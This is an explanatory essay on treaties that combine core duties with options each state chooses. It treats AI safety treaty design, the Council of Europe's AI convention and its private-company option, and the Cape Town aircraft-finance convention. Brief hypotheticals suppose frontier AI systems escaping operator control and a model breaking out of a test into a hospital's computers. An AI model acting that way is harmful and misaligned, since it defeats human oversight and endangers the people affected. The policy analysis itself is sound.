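# AI safety treaties with a common core and options that each state chooses

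## How a treaty can fix a core and leave listed options to states

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. Many treaties bind all their parties to the same text. Others set core duties for every party and list further provisions that each state may accept, decline or choose between. Each state announces its choice when it joins. Treaties on labour standards, aircraft finance, the law of the sea and conventional weapons use some version of this design.

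A treaty with a fixed core and listed options might also suit AI safety. Its rules would govern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, and would aim to prevent serious harm from misuse, accidents or systems that escape human control. The states that build such systems would need to join, above all the United States and China, which are rivals and keep much of the relevant work secret for military or commercial reasons. A treaty that gives both countries identical duties in every detail may attract neither. Yet Villalobos and Maas report in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that most proposals for new international AI institutions omit any detailed analysis of treaty design.

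### From signature to legal duty

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (official British text, Her Majesty's Stationery Office, 1980) sets out the rules for making treaties. Diplomats adopted it in 1969, and it took effect in 1980. Negotiators first settle a treaty's wording, which two thirds of the states at a conference can adopt unless they agree on another rule. States then sign. For most large treaties, signing does not yet bind a state to the treaty's terms, but Article 18 forbids a signatory to defeat the treaty's object and purpose unless it has made clear that it will not become a party.

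A state formally consents to a treaty by ratifying it, often after a vote in its parliament. A state that never signed can usually accede, which has the same effect. Either way, it sends a document to the depositary, the government or international organisation that receives and publishes ratifications and declarations. For many treaties this is the Secretary-General of the United Nations. The duties begin only when the treaty enters into force. The treaty sets the terms for this, commonly a given number of ratifications. If it sets none, it enters into force once every negotiating state has consented.

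Years can pass between these steps. The United States signed the Vienna Convention in 1970 but has not ratified it, although American officials treat much of it as customary law, which binds states through their general practice. China acceded in 1997. The United Nations' undated status list, *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, lists 116 parties.

### The parts of the design

An invented article from an imaginary AI treaty shows how the pieces fit together.

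> 1. Each Party shall notify the other Parties within 72 hours when a frontier AI system on its territory escapes its operator's control.
> 2. Each Party shall admit international inspectors to its largest AI data centres. A Party may declare, when it joins, that it does not accept this paragraph.
> 3. A Party may declare that it accepts the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice over disputes about paragraph 1 with any other Party that has made the same declaration.
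> 4. Each Party shall declare whether (a) a government body or (b) auditors whom the government licenses will test frontier AI systems before release. If a Party declares nothing, (a) applies.
> 5. No Party may make a reservation to this article, except as paragraph 2 permits.

Paragraph 1 is a core rule, which binds every party and which none can decline. Paragraphs 2 to 4 contain options, and a state makes its choices in a formal statement called a declaration. The inspection duty is an opt-out, which binds every party except those that decline it. The court's jurisdiction is an opt-in, which binds only those that accept it. It also has a matching rule, under which it applies between two states only if both have made the declaration. *Fifth report on reservations to treaties* (Pellet, 2000) cites the model for this, a clause in the Court's Statute under which a state accepts jurisdiction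 only towards states "accepting the same obligation". Under paragraph 4, every party must have its systems tested and can choose only the tester.

Each option needs a default, the rule for a state that declares nothing. Here a silent state must admit inspectors, stays outside the Court's jurisdiction and has a government body do the testing. Galbraith's *Treaty Options* (2013) draws on observed state behaviour and behavioural economics to argue that the framing of such choices strongly affects what states do. By contrast, a rational-choice account would predict that the default hardly matters, because a state can depart from it with one diplomatic note. *Why legal form matters at international climate negotiations*, published by Climate Home News, applied Galbraith's findings on opt-in and opt-out clauses to the climate agreement then under negotiation. Drafters may use opt-ins for the duties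 that states like least, in which case low acceptance would reflect the duty as well as the framing. Even so, anyone drafting paragraph 2 should consider carefully whether to frame it as an opt-in or an opt-out.

### What makes a choice valid

Until about the middle of the twentieth century, lawyers treated a treaty as indivisible, so a state had to accept all of it or stay out. *Clauses Providing Possibility of Choice in International Treaties* (Takó, 2023) describes an early exception. The Treaty of Versailles had created both the League of Nations and the International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets labour standards by treaty. The United States wanted to join the ILO but not the League, and in 1934 it did so by accepting only Part XIII of the treaty. No other state objected. The International Court of Justice went further in a 1951 advisory opinion on the Genocide Convention. The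 Court considered complete uniformity realistic only among a small number of parties, and held that the aim of wide membership can justify departures from it as long as they respect the treaty's object and purpose.

Article 17 of the Vienna Convention makes this a general rule of law. Under its first paragraph, a state can consent to part of a treaty only if the treaty permits it or the other contracting states agree. Under the second, when a treaty offers a choice between differing provisions, a state's consent takes effect only if it makes clear which provisions it has chosen. The Secretary-General has applied this strictly. Takó notes that when states tried to join the 1980 convention on conventional weapons without naming the protocols they accepted, he held back the deposit of their accessions until they named them. A default avoids this problem by settling in advance which provisions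 apply to a state that doesn't choose.

Commentators disagree about how much Article 17 matters. A Springer commentary, *Consent to be bound by part of a treaty*, calls it "scarcely relevant in practice" and one of the Convention's more superfluous provisions. Pellet, the United Nations' former special rapporteur on reservations, found that clauses offering a choice are fairly common. Both can be right, because when a treaty itself lists the options and sets the deadline, states follow its terms and don't need the general rule in Article 17.

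### What a reservation does between two states

A reservation is a statement a state makes when signing or joining a treaty that excludes or changes the legal effect of a provision for that state. The state writes the reservation itself, and the treaty does not have to provide for its wording in advance. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection, Armenia used a reservation to the Vienna Convention in 2006 to decline to be bound by Article 66, which covers settling disputes in court or by arbitration.

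Under Article 19, a state may make a reservation unless the treaty prohibits it, the treaty allows only specified reservations that do not include it, or it is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Articles 20 and 21 govern a reservation's effects, which differ between pairs of states. Suppose the invented article had no paragraph 5, and State A joined with a reservation exempting military systems from the 72-hour notice.

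- State B accepts the reservation, or lets twelve months pass without objecting, which counts as acceptance. A owes B no notice about military systems, and B owes A none either.
- State C objects but does not oppose the treaty's entry into force with A. The notice duty still does not apply between them so far as military systems are concerned, so C ends up roughly where B did.
- State D objects and states definitely that it will have no treaty relations with A. The treaty does not operate between those two at all.

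B, C and D still owe one another the full duty. An objection therefore has little effect on A unless the objector is willing to have no treaty with A, and a state that badly wants A in the treaty will hesitate to go that far. However, a reservation needs acceptance by all parties if the small number of negotiating states and the treaty's purpose show that applying the whole treaty among all of them is an essential condition of each state's consent. A treaty among a handful of AI powers could well fall under that rule.

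The mutual release between A and B is a mild deterrent when the duty is a service that states perform for each other, such as notifying each other of an incident. It deters much less when the duty concerns conduct at home. If A exempts its military laboratories from safety testing, B gains nothing from a corresponding right to leave its own systems untested.

### Why drafters list the exits in advance

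The Vienna rules leave room for dispute over matters such as what a treaty's object and purpose is and who decides. In 1993 the International Law Commission, the United Nations' body of legal experts, found the rules too general to guide states, according to its *Reservations to treaties*. Another eighteen years of work produced the guidelines in the Centre for International Law's *2011 Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties* (2011). Under these guidelines, the depositary examines whether a reservation is in due and proper form and can raise a problem with the state concerned, but it still does not rule on the substance.

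A closed list of options removes most of these arguments. The negotiators decide beforehand which duties are optional, every government sees the list before it ratifies, and states that pick the same option have the same obligations. Pellet quotes Georges Droz, a former official of the Hague Conference on Private International Law, who described reservations as "surgical", since they amputate part of the treaty, and options as "therapeutic", since they adapt it to particular needs.

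Under the 2011 guide, an option that a state takes up by accepting an extra duty or choosing between provisions is not a reservation, but an opt-out made on joining is. Because the treaty expressly authorises that opt-out, other states need not accept it unless the treaty provides otherwise. Paragraph 5 of the invented article therefore contains an exception, without which the ban on reservations would be hard to reconcile with paragraph 2. Someone must also check for reservations made under other names. Under the guide, a statement made despite a ban is presumed not to be a reservation, but it is one if the state in fact means to exclude or change a duty.

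The ILO has the longest experience of banning reservations while giving states options. It has refused reservations since its foundation, arguing that employers' and workers' delegates help to adopt its conventions, so governments cannot rewrite them alone. In 1989 it declined to register a ratification by Belize that contained two reservations. Yet its conventions often allow states to exclude provisions by declaration, and sometimes require a declaration. Pellet finds the ILO's theory unconvincing, because a statement that excludes a provision fits the definition of a reservation whatever its author calls it. His legal argument is stronger, but the ILO's drafting is still worth copying. Its 1952 convention on social security requires each state to accept at least three of nine parts. A 1938 convention on labour statistics allowed a state to exclude certain parts but required it to report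 every year on its progress towards applying them. A 1949 convention let each state choose between abolishing profit-making employment agencies and regulating them, and a state that chose regulation could later switch to abolition.

### Other ways to accommodate differences

A treaty with no options is the easiest to read and police, because each party knows what every other party must do. But if a state seriously objects to one clause, either it stays out or the negotiators weaken the clause for everybody to bring it in.

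Villalobos and Maas define a framework convention as a treaty that begins a two-step process. The first agreement sets objectives, broad duties and standing bodies such as a conference of the parties, and later protocols supply the detail. A protocol is a separate agreement attached to the treaty, which states usually join separately, so it resembles an opt-in. However, a state that joins a treaty with options can read every option on the day it ratifies, whereas a state that joins a framework convention does so before its protocols have been negotiated, and those negotiations may fail. A treaty can also combine detailed initial rules with later protocols. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste set detailed rules on transport at once and left liability to a protocol. Villalobos and Maas favour such a hybrid for AI, with firm duties where states already agree, and warn that a convention without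 them may prove as ineffective as many of its predecessors.

National pledges give states the most freedom. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015 on climate change, each party must prepare and communicate a national contribution, renew it every five years and pursue domestic measures to achieve it. Each party sets its own target, and the agreement does not legally require the party to meet it. Nearly every state joined, but the pledges are hard to compare because one government may promise an absolute cut in emissions and another a cut per unit of economic output. AI pledges would probably be even harder to compare, because safety has no common unit like a tonne of carbon dioxide. Under a treaty with a core and listed options, states would at least share a minimum and choose from options with fixed wording.

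### Wide membership and cheap choices

Pellet observes that states look for flexibility especially when a treaty touches sensitive matters or imposes heavy burdens, and when its parties differ so much that uniform rules do not fit them. An AI safety treaty would meet both conditions. One government may have a regulator that can test a company's system before release, while another has to rely on private auditors because its law gives no official that power. A third may accept foreign inspectors in commercial data centres but never in military ones. If the treaty offers options, all three can join, and the duties they share become binding law between them.

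The objection is that each state may choose only the options that require no change from it. A government that already runs a testing body picks government testing, a government with secrets declines inspection, and neither changes its conduct. Requiring a minimum number of options is only a limited remedy. The European Social Charter of 1961 requires each party to accept at least five of seven listed articles, and at least ten articles or 45 numbered paragraphs in all. Hungary's declaration on joining, which Takó reproduces, named twelve articles, including exactly five of the seven. It left out the other two, on social security and migrant workers. Hungary's choices show that a state can meet a minimum exactly and still leave out substantial subjects, though they do not prove that it was avoiding expensive obligations.

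Choosing an option that requires only what a state already does still has some value, because the state can no longer stop without breaching the treaty, and other parties gain the right to complain if it does. Whether that is enough depends on the treaty's subject. Takó reports a common view among scholars that, on matters affecting the whole international community, broad cooperation with fewer shared elements is better than a detailed agreement among a few states. That view fits frontier AI poorly, because only a few states now build the most capable systems, and a hundred other members would not make up for the absence of one of them. The better argument for options in an AI treaty rests on secrecy and rivalry among those few states.

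To judge a treaty of this design, it helps to ask how many states join and how many of them choose each option. If a hundred states ratify but ninety-seven opt out of inspection, only three have agreed to be inspected. It also helps to ask how transparent the treaty is. Other states must be able to read each state's declaration, which a competent depositary can ensure, and to verify that the state does what it declared. For AI, verification is much harder than making the declarations available.

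General treaty law offers few ways to enforce a treaty when a state breaks it. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention, if a state materially breaches a treaty with many parties, the others can unanimously agree to suspend or end it, either with the offender or among all parties. A party specially affected by the breach can also seek to suspend the treaty between itself and the offender. But suspending a safety treaty may harm the complaining state as much as the offender. Options complicate enforcement further, because a state that declined inspections for itself may have no right to complain when another party turns inspectors away.

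## The Council of Europe's AI convention and its choice on private companies

The first binding international treaty on AI has a fixed core and lists one main option, which concerns private companies. The Council of Europe drew it up. This organisation of 46 states promotes human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and is separate from the European Union (EU). The treaty's full title is Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. Governments first signed it in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU all did so that day. By October 2026 only the EU had ratified it. There is therefore some evidence of how governments bargained over the option, a little of what they chose, and none yet of whether they honour their commitments.

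### Duties for every party

The treaty text, which the Council of Europe (2024) published as number 225 in its treaty series, covers AI systems throughout their lifecycle. Each party must keep AI consistent with its human-rights obligations and protect its democratic processes and courts from misuse of the technology. The text then lists principles such as human dignity, transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability, which each party puts into effect in a manner appropriate to its own legal system. Some duties are more concrete:

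- Article 14 concerns remedies. Where a system could significantly affect human rights, people must be able to get enough information to contest its decisions, and must have a way to complain to an authority.
- Under Article 15, each party must seek to ensure, as appropriate, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system and not a human.
- Article 16 requires measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks, including testing before first use where appropriate. Each party must also assess whether certain uses call for a moratorium or a ban.
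- Article 26 requires at least one independent national body, with enough powers and resources, to oversee compliance.

A state may already do much of this. Most of the articles require it to "adopt or maintain" measures, so existing laws can suffice. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024), guidance, circulars and court rulings can also suffice, and the convention creates no new human rights. The report is the fullest public guide to what the drafters meant, though it is not an authoritative interpretation. The drafters also planned a risk assessment method, HUDERIA, which the Council of Europe's *AI Policy Summit 2024* (2024) describes as voluntary.

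### The choice in Article 3

Article 3 treats government use of AI differently from use by companies. It works in three steps.

1. Each party applies the convention to its public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. A company that runs a benefits system for a ministry falls under this rule.
2. Each party must also address the risks that arise from all other private activity. This is a core rule.
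3. Each party must declare how it will carry out that second duty. It can apply the convention's own duties, in Articles 4 to 22, to private actors, or it can take "other appropriate measures".

Suppose a bank's AI system rejects a loan applicant. If the system could significantly affect human rights, a state that applies the convention's own duties must have measures that let the applicant contest the decision and complain. A state that declared other measures must still address risks such as racial discrimination in lending, but it might do so by issuing guidance or relying on a code of conduct that banks adopt voluntarily. The explanatory report expressly allows administrative and voluntary measures and does not require new legislation.

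The option has limits. Any measures a state takes must conform with the convention's object and purpose, which is to make AI activities fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to the explanatory report, a state can't simply acknowledge a risk and do nothing more about it. It also may not use the clause to limit its existing international human rights obligations, though this rule adds no new duties. These limits are vague, and the convention gives no court the power to apply them.

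The two choices also differ less than they appear to, because the convention's own duties are broad and a state can meet many of them through administrative measures too. The main practical difference is that a state that accepts those duties for companies has a list of subjects to cover, such as remedies, notice, documentation and testing, and other parties can compare its conduct with that list. They have no such list for a state that declared other measures.

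A party can amend its declaration at any time by sending a new one to the depositary, the Secretary General of the Council of Europe. Article 3 sets no notice period, requires nobody's consent and lets a party switch either way between the convention's own duties and other measures. The drafters expected states that chose other measures to develop their approach as they learned to regulate the private sector. But a party could also switch from the convention's duties to other measures, and do so faster than it could leave the convention, which takes at least three months. The 1949 ILO convention on employment agencies, by comparison, provided for a switch to the stricter choice.

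A state must make its declaration when it signs or ratifies, but the convention doesn't say what applies if it makes none. The Council of Europe's Secretary General could perhaps hold back a ratification that lacks the declaration, as the UN Secretary-General did with incomplete ratifications of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but the text doesn't provide for this.

### How the clause arose

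A committee of the Council of Europe's members negotiated the text from 2022. The EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, also took part. Governments did not publish their negotiating positions, so accounts of the talks rely on leaks and interviews. Global Partners Digital (2024), a civil-society observer in the talks, describes the treatment of private companies as the most contentious issue throughout.

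The first public draft, in June 2022, covered both public and private actors. By July 2023 the draft no longer regulated companies directly. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell 2025), a Global Public Policy Institute study that draws on interviews, attributes the pressure for this change mainly to the United States. Congress was still debating whether to regulate AI, and the Biden administration could act only within existing law. American officials did not want a treaty to get ahead of domestic policy, so they pushed for one that focused on government use. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed them in seeking flexibility on private companies.

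The European Commission wanted the convention to cover private companies. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* describes a long back-and-forth in which the Commission insisted on this while trying to keep the United States, Canada and Japan on board. The Commission had less at stake than its position suggests, because the EU was writing its own AI Act, which covers companies as well as public bodies and would not be weakened by a weaker treaty. Hoxtell reports that EU officials knew compliance with the Act would satisfy the convention. Many EU governments, including those of France and Germany, also thought broad participation was more important than an ambitious text.

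By early 2024 the talks had stalled. *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*, published at the time by the law firm Akin Gump, reports that the EU proposed an opt-out from the provisions on private companies. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us about global AI* attributes the opt-out to the United States and its non-European allies, and adds that the EU compromised because the Americans might otherwise have left the talks. Both accounts may be partly right, since the EU could have proposed an opt-out as a fallback from full coverage and Washington could have found it acceptable. The Council of Europe says the committee adopted its text unanimously on 14 March 2024.

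Neither side got a default in its favour. If Galbraith is right about the effect of framing, a true opt-out would have brought more companies under the convention's own duties. The final clause at least makes every government choose openly, so none can gain by staying silent.

### Exemptions, federal states and reservations

The convention excludes some activities, including national defence, for every party without requiring a declaration. The drafters took the defence exclusion from the Council of Europe's own statute, which keeps defence out of the organisation's work.

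The exemption for national security is narrower. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still comply with international law and respect the party's democratic institutions. The exemption covers only those uses of a system that relate to these interests. If a police force and an intelligence service buy the same face-recognition software, the convention covers its use in ordinary criminal investigations but not in counter-espionage. In practice each government will decide for itself which uses are exempt, because the convention does not require it to seek anyone's approval.

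The convention also does not cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. According to the explanatory report, once a developer makes a system available, the system should in principle comply with the convention, including in its design and development.

These exemptions are less transparent than the choice on companies. A government that chooses other measures for its companies has to announce it, but one that relies on the security exemption does not have to tell anyone.

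Article 33 also lets federal states reserve the right to take on duties in a way that fits their constitutional division of powers, provided that the convention applies to the central government. Where states or provinces control the relevant legislation and have no constitutional duty to act, the federal government must inform them of the convention's provisions, recommend those provisions and encourage action. Article 34 forbids all other reservations. The choice on companies is still allowed because choosing between a treaty's provisions is not a reservation.

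These clauses could leave a federal party with few firm duties. If the United States ratified with the federal reservation and declared that it would use "other appropriate measures" for companies, it would have to apply the convention to federal agencies, except in defence and national security work, and encourage the fifty states to act on matters under their control. It would also have to address the risks from companies, but could try to do so through voluntary agreements, without a new act of Congress.

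### Signatures, ratifications and declarations

By October 2026, twenty states and the EU had signed the convention, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database. Fifteen of the states belong to the Council of Europe: Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The other five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Six of the eleven non-member states that negotiated the convention, including Australia and Mexico, had not signed it.

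The convention is not yet in force. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, and no state has followed. It takes effect just over three months after it has five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts only towards the five. No EU country has signed in its own right, so the three would have to come from the fifteen members above unless others sign.

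Only three signatories have made the declaration that Article 3 requires.

| Signatory | Date of declaration | Choice for private companies | Measures named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 5 September 2024, on signing | The convention's own duties | None |
| Ukraine | 15 May 2025, on signing | Other appropriate measures | None |
| EU | 15 May 2026, on ratifying | The convention's own duties | The AI Act, with other EU law where relevant |

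The remaining eighteen, including the United States, must declare their choice if they ratify. The Council of Europe publishes the declarations on its treaty office's website, and the Secretary General must also notify the parties and signatories. But Ukraine's declaration repeats the treaty's phrase about other appropriate measures without identifying any. Article 3 appears to allow this, because it requires a state to declare which route it will take but does not clearly require it to list the measures.

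### Reports and meetings, but no sanctions

Once the convention is in force, each party must report to the Conference of the Parties on what it has done about both public and private uses of AI. The first report is due within two years of the state becoming a party, and later ones are due periodically. The Conference, made up of the parties' representatives, decides what form the reports take. A state that declares other measures without naming them could therefore leave the other parties uninformed about them for up to two years.

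The Conference can discuss problems, including the effects of particular declarations, and recommend how to interpret the convention. Parties should consider its recommendations in good faith but don't have to follow them. The convention sets no timetable for meetings. The Secretary General calls one when necessary, or when a majority of the parties or the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers asks for it. The Conference cannot inspect a company, fine a government or suspend a party for breaking its AI duties. It can restrict the participation of a party that has lost its membership of the Council of Europe over a serious violation of the organisation's basic principles, but the violation need not involve AI.

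If two parties disagree about the convention, Article 29 requires them to seek a settlement by negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice. They can ask the Conference to help, but they can go to court only if both agree. The general right to suspend a treaty after a material breach would give the complaining state little leverage, since most of the convention's duties protect people inside each country rather than other governments.

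National oversight bodies therefore provide the main check. They must work independently and have adequate powers, but under Article 26 they oversee the convention's duties as each party has put them into effect. In a country that declared other measures, the oversight body would largely check whether the government and companies followed measures the government itself had chosen.

### Whether the option emptied the treaty

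The sharpest criticism came from the Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments. In a unanimous opinion given before the Committee of Ministers adopted the text, the Assembly pointed out that private entities develop and deploy many AI systems, and called the separate treatment of companies a "significant loophole". The campaign group CAIDP, which took part in the process, reports in *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* that the Assembly also urged member states to recognise the convention's full application to private actors when they ratify. Of the fifteen member states that have signed, only Norway has so far declared that it will apply the convention's own duties to private actors. In a separate statement, CAIDP objected that the text did not fully cover private-sector systems, which it said have the greatest impact.

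Hoxtell also expects the treatment of companies and national security to limit the convention's effectiveness, though he says its flexible principles make it easier to join and to adapt. But he goes too far in describing most private activity as exempt, because every party must address the risks from private companies and the option affects only how it does so. The option also doesn't change the duties on public authorities, which matter a great deal for human rights because governments use AI in policing, border control and decisions about benefits.

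The argument for the option is that key states would otherwise have stayed out of the convention. Accounts of the negotiations support this for the United States, although nobody can test it. But two years after signing, the United States has not ratified the convention, and neither has any other state.

*Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business publication Portfolio, suggests why governments hesitate to ratify. Ratification can require a legal review or new domestic rules, and once the convention is in force, the Conference may develop common expectations that governments would find awkward. Portfolio borrows the term "expressive hard law" from the lawyer Mujib Jimoh for a binding treaty that so far works mainly as a signal. A government that signs can claim to support human rights in AI before it has to change much at home. Two years is not unusually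 long for a treaty, though, as the Vienna Convention took more than ten.

The EU's choice fits the objection that states pick whatever requires no change. It accepted the more demanding duties for companies because its AI Act already contained rules that met them. The American negotiators wanted flexibility because the US had no such law. But if the convention takes effect, the EU could no longer repeal those rules without replacing them or changing a public declaration.

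On balance, the option weakened the convention but did not make it meaningless. Its worst part is the open-ended phrase "other appropriate measures", which has no minimum standard and creates no clear duty to name the measures. The negotiators could have required each government to name its measures in its declaration and to give notice before moving to a weaker choice. Neither requirement would have forced Congress to regulate companies. Whether the American negotiators would have accepted them is unknown, but they would have been a much smaller concession than full coverage of companies.

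### What the convention could do for frontier AI

Some of the convention's duties could help with the safety of frontier AI. A powerful model that helped criminals attack a hospital or make a biological weapon would threaten people's rights to life and health, so the duty to manage risks in Article 16 would cover more than discrimination and privacy. A government could rely on that article to require developers to test a model before release, or when considering whether to ban a dangerous use. Article 25 also requires parties to exchange relevant information on significant risks to human rights, including risks that arise in research. This duty applies despite the exemption for research, but only "as appropriate" and with no deadline.

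The convention was not designed for dangers that arise before a model's release. It sets no special rules for the most capable models, does not require escaped systems to be reported within a fixed time, and gives foreign inspectors no right to enter a data centre. Much of the relevant work is military or still in development. The convention does not define "available for use", so it is unclear whether the phrase covers an unreleased model that a company uses to run its own research. If the model broke out of a test and entered a hospital's computers, the convention would probably cover the test, since the test could interfere with patients' privacy. But a government that had declared other measures would still have wide discretion over what to require of the developer.

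The convention also gives little evidence about whether rival states could agree on a treaty. China took no part in the negotiations. According to Hoxtell, the Biden administration saw them partly as a way for like-minded democracies to agree on the responsible use of AI, and some of those involved regarded the treaty as a tool in the contest with China. Chatham House likewise describes the convention as a framework for countries that share the same values. A state that is outside the Council of Europe and took no part in the negotiations can join only by invitation, although the Parliamentary Assembly describes the convention as open to all states worldwide. The Committee of Ministers can issue an invitation only after the convention enters into force and only if every existing party consents, so any single party could keep China out.

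## The Cape Town Convention on aircraft finance

The Council of Europe's AI convention is too new to show how states use their options over time, or what happens when a state breaks its commitments. The Cape Town Convention on International Interests in Mobile Equipment has a much longer record, having applied to aircraft since 2006. It helps banks and leasing companies recover aircraft from airlines that stop paying. The United States, China, India and Russia are all parties to it. In the past few years, foreign owners have failed to get aircraft back from both India and Russia, with very different results.

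A diplomatic conference in Cape Town adopted the convention and a separate Aircraft Protocol in November 2001. The convention sets general rules for valuable equipment that crosses borders, and the protocol adapts them to aircraft. The two operate as a single treaty, and the protocol prevails where they conflict. The depositary is the International Institute for the Unification of Private Law (UNIDROIT), an intergovernmental body in Rome that drafts commercial law.

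### Why lenders wanted a treaty

Airlines rarely buy aircraft with their own cash. Either a bank lends the money and takes a security interest (a right to seize and sell the aircraft if the airline stops paying), or a leasing company buys the aircraft and rents it to the airline. Both the bank and the leasing company rely on being able to get the aircraft back.

Repossessing an aircraft can be difficult when it is in another country. Suppose an Irish company leases a jet to a foreign airline, and the airline runs out of money. The local courts may treat the lease differently from Irish courts. They may also take years to decide, and whoever is running the insolvent airline will want to keep the jet flying. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, traces the problem mainly to differences in how legal systems treat security interests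 and leases. Lenders can't be sure what their rights are worth, so they lend less or charge more.

### The core rules on lenders' rights

The *Convention on International Interests in Mobile Equipment* (2001) creates a right called an international interest. A party can hold one by lending against an aircraft, selling it but keeping ownership until the last payment, or leasing it out. The contract must be in writing and identify the aircraft, and whoever grants the interest must have the power to do so. A loan contract must also make clear which debts the aircraft secures.

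The lender then enters its interest in an online International Registry, which ICAO supervises. The registry records the date and time of every entry, and anyone can search it by an aircraft's manufacturer, model and serial number. A registered interest ranks ahead of any interest registered later or not at all. If two banks lend against the same jet, the bank that registers first outranks the other, even if the other signed its contract earlier. Courts in every state that has joined must respect this ranking, except that a state may protect certain local claims by declaration.

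If the airline stops paying, the lender can take back the aircraft. The *Protocol to the Convention on International Interests in Mobile Equipment* adds two important remedies. If the airline agreed in advance, as lenders normally require, the lender can have the aircraft removed from the national register and can export it. An aircraft can't change registers until the old one releases it, so a lender that takes back a jet but can't de-register it can do little with it.

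The convention applies if the borrower is in a state that has joined, wherever the lender is. A bank in France, which has not joined, has the same rights against an Indian airline as a bank in the United States. The protocol's core also excludes military, customs and police aircraft, and no state needs to make a declaration for this limit to apply.

### Alternatives A and B

According to UNIDROIT's *Declarations Arranged by Article Deposited Under the Cape Town Convention*, the negotiators found that some provisions, such as those that let a lender act without going to court, could clash with basic principles of some legal systems. They made these provisions optional so that states with such systems could still join.

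The most important option concerns insolvency, when an airline can't pay its debts and either an administrator takes over its affairs or the airline continues to run them under court supervision. Article XI of the protocol offers two alternatives.

Alternative A sets a deadline for the administrator of an insolvent airline. Suppose an airline with six leased jets enters insolvency on 1 March, in a state that has declared a waiting period of 60 days. The administrator must maintain the jets in the meantime. By 30 April it must either pay all the arrears and agree to meet every future payment, or hand the jets over. After that date nobody may block or delay the lender, and the aviation authorities have five working days to de-register the jets and allow their export. If the administrator keeps the jets and then misses a payment, there is no second waiting period. Goode (2024) emphasises in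 *The Aircraft Protocol to the Cape Town Convention* that the court can neither halt the recovery nor change the terms of the agreement.

Alternative B leaves much more to the courts. If the lender asks, the administrator must say, within a period that the state has declared, whether it will pay or let the lender take the aircraft under national law. If it doesn't answer, or promises the aircraft and fails to deliver it, a court may let the lender take possession. The court sets the conditions and can demand additional guarantees.

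A state that chooses neither keeps its own insolvency law. The administrator must still recognise an international interest that the lender registered before the insolvency began, but national law decides when the lender gets the aircraft back. Under this default, a state that makes no choice takes on few obligations, and the applicable rule is clear. The Council of Europe's convention has no such default.

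A state must adopt the whole of Alternative A or the whole of Alternative B, though it can assign different types of insolvency proceeding to each. Its choice also binds courts in other countries, so the treaty needs no matching rule for insolvency. If an Indian airline becomes insolvent while one of its jets is in Singapore, the Singaporean court must apply the two-month waiting period that India declared, not Singapore's own 30 days.

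### Other declarations, and changes to them

The convention makes one declaration compulsory. Under Article 54(2), each state must say whether lenders need a court's permission to use remedies that the treaty does not itself require them to seek in court. Neither answer is the default, so a state can't get the rule it prefers by staying silent.

States can also opt in to several other articles of the protocol. Article X sets deadlines for courts to give a lender temporary relief, such as an order grounding the aircraft, before deciding the full case. Article XIII lets an airline sign an authorisation for the lender to de-register and export the aircraft, and the airline can't revoke it without the lender's consent. Article VIII lets the two sides choose which country's law governs their contract, and Article XII requires courts to help foreign courts with insolvencies.

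Article 39 works differently, because a state writes much of the declaration itself. It can list claims that will outrank a lender's interest even if they are unregistered. Afghanistan's declaration covers unpaid wages that have arisen since the airline breached the financing contract, and the claims of repairers who still hold the aircraft. China's covers every such claim that ranks ahead of secured lenders under Chinese law, with examples including wages, taxes and bankruptcy costs. Lenders therefore need a Chinese lawyer to tell them how much China's declaration covers.

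Even where the treaty fixes the wording of an option, a state must draft its declaration carefully. UNIDROIT (2022) offers numbered model forms, which many governments have copied almost word for word. The forms help states avoid ambiguities like the one in Namibia's declaration on court permission, which says that lenders may act "with leave of the court". This could mean that lenders must ask a judge or only that they can.

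The treaty bans reservations, so a state can depart from its rules only through the declarations it permits. A state may change most of these later, but a change takes effect only after about six months, and the old rules still protect rights that arose before then. The Democratic Republic of the Congo, for example, notified UNIDROIT on 28 April 2025 that it was choosing Alternative A, and the choice took effect on 1 November. A state that later dropped Alternative A couldn't remove its protection from loans already made. Withdrawal from the treaty takes twelve months and doesn't affect existing rights either. These rules give lenders advance notice of changes, which the Council of Europe's convention does not.

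### What states chose

The Aircraft Protocol had 87 parties on 17 April 2026, according to UNIDROIT's *Implementation and status of the Cape Town Convention and the Aircraft Protocol* (2026). Georgia and Lithuania were the latest to join, both in August 2025. UNIDROIT's table *Cape Town Convention and Aircraft Protocol* shows how many declarations UNIDROIT had received on each option as of 4 June 2026.

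| Option | How it works | Declarations |
|---|---|---|
| Airline can authorise de-registration and export (Article XIII) | Opt-in | 68 |
| Freedom to choose the governing law (Article VIII) | Opt-in | 67 |
| Courts help foreign courts with insolvencies (Article XII) | Opt-in | 64 |
| Deadlines for temporary court relief (Article X) | Opt-in, wholly or partly | 55 |
| Alternative A on insolvency | Choice between alternatives | 60 |
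| Alternative B on insolvency | Choice between alternatives | 2 |
| Limits on temporary relief or on which courts can grant it (Article 55) | Opt-out, wholly or partly | 8 |
| Exclusion of purely domestic transactions (Article 50) | Opt-out | 6 |

All 87 states made the compulsory declaration on whether lenders need court permission to use their remedies. Sixteen of them, including China, Brazil, Spain and Saudi Arabia, clearly require permission for at least most remedies. Nearly all the others let lenders act without it.

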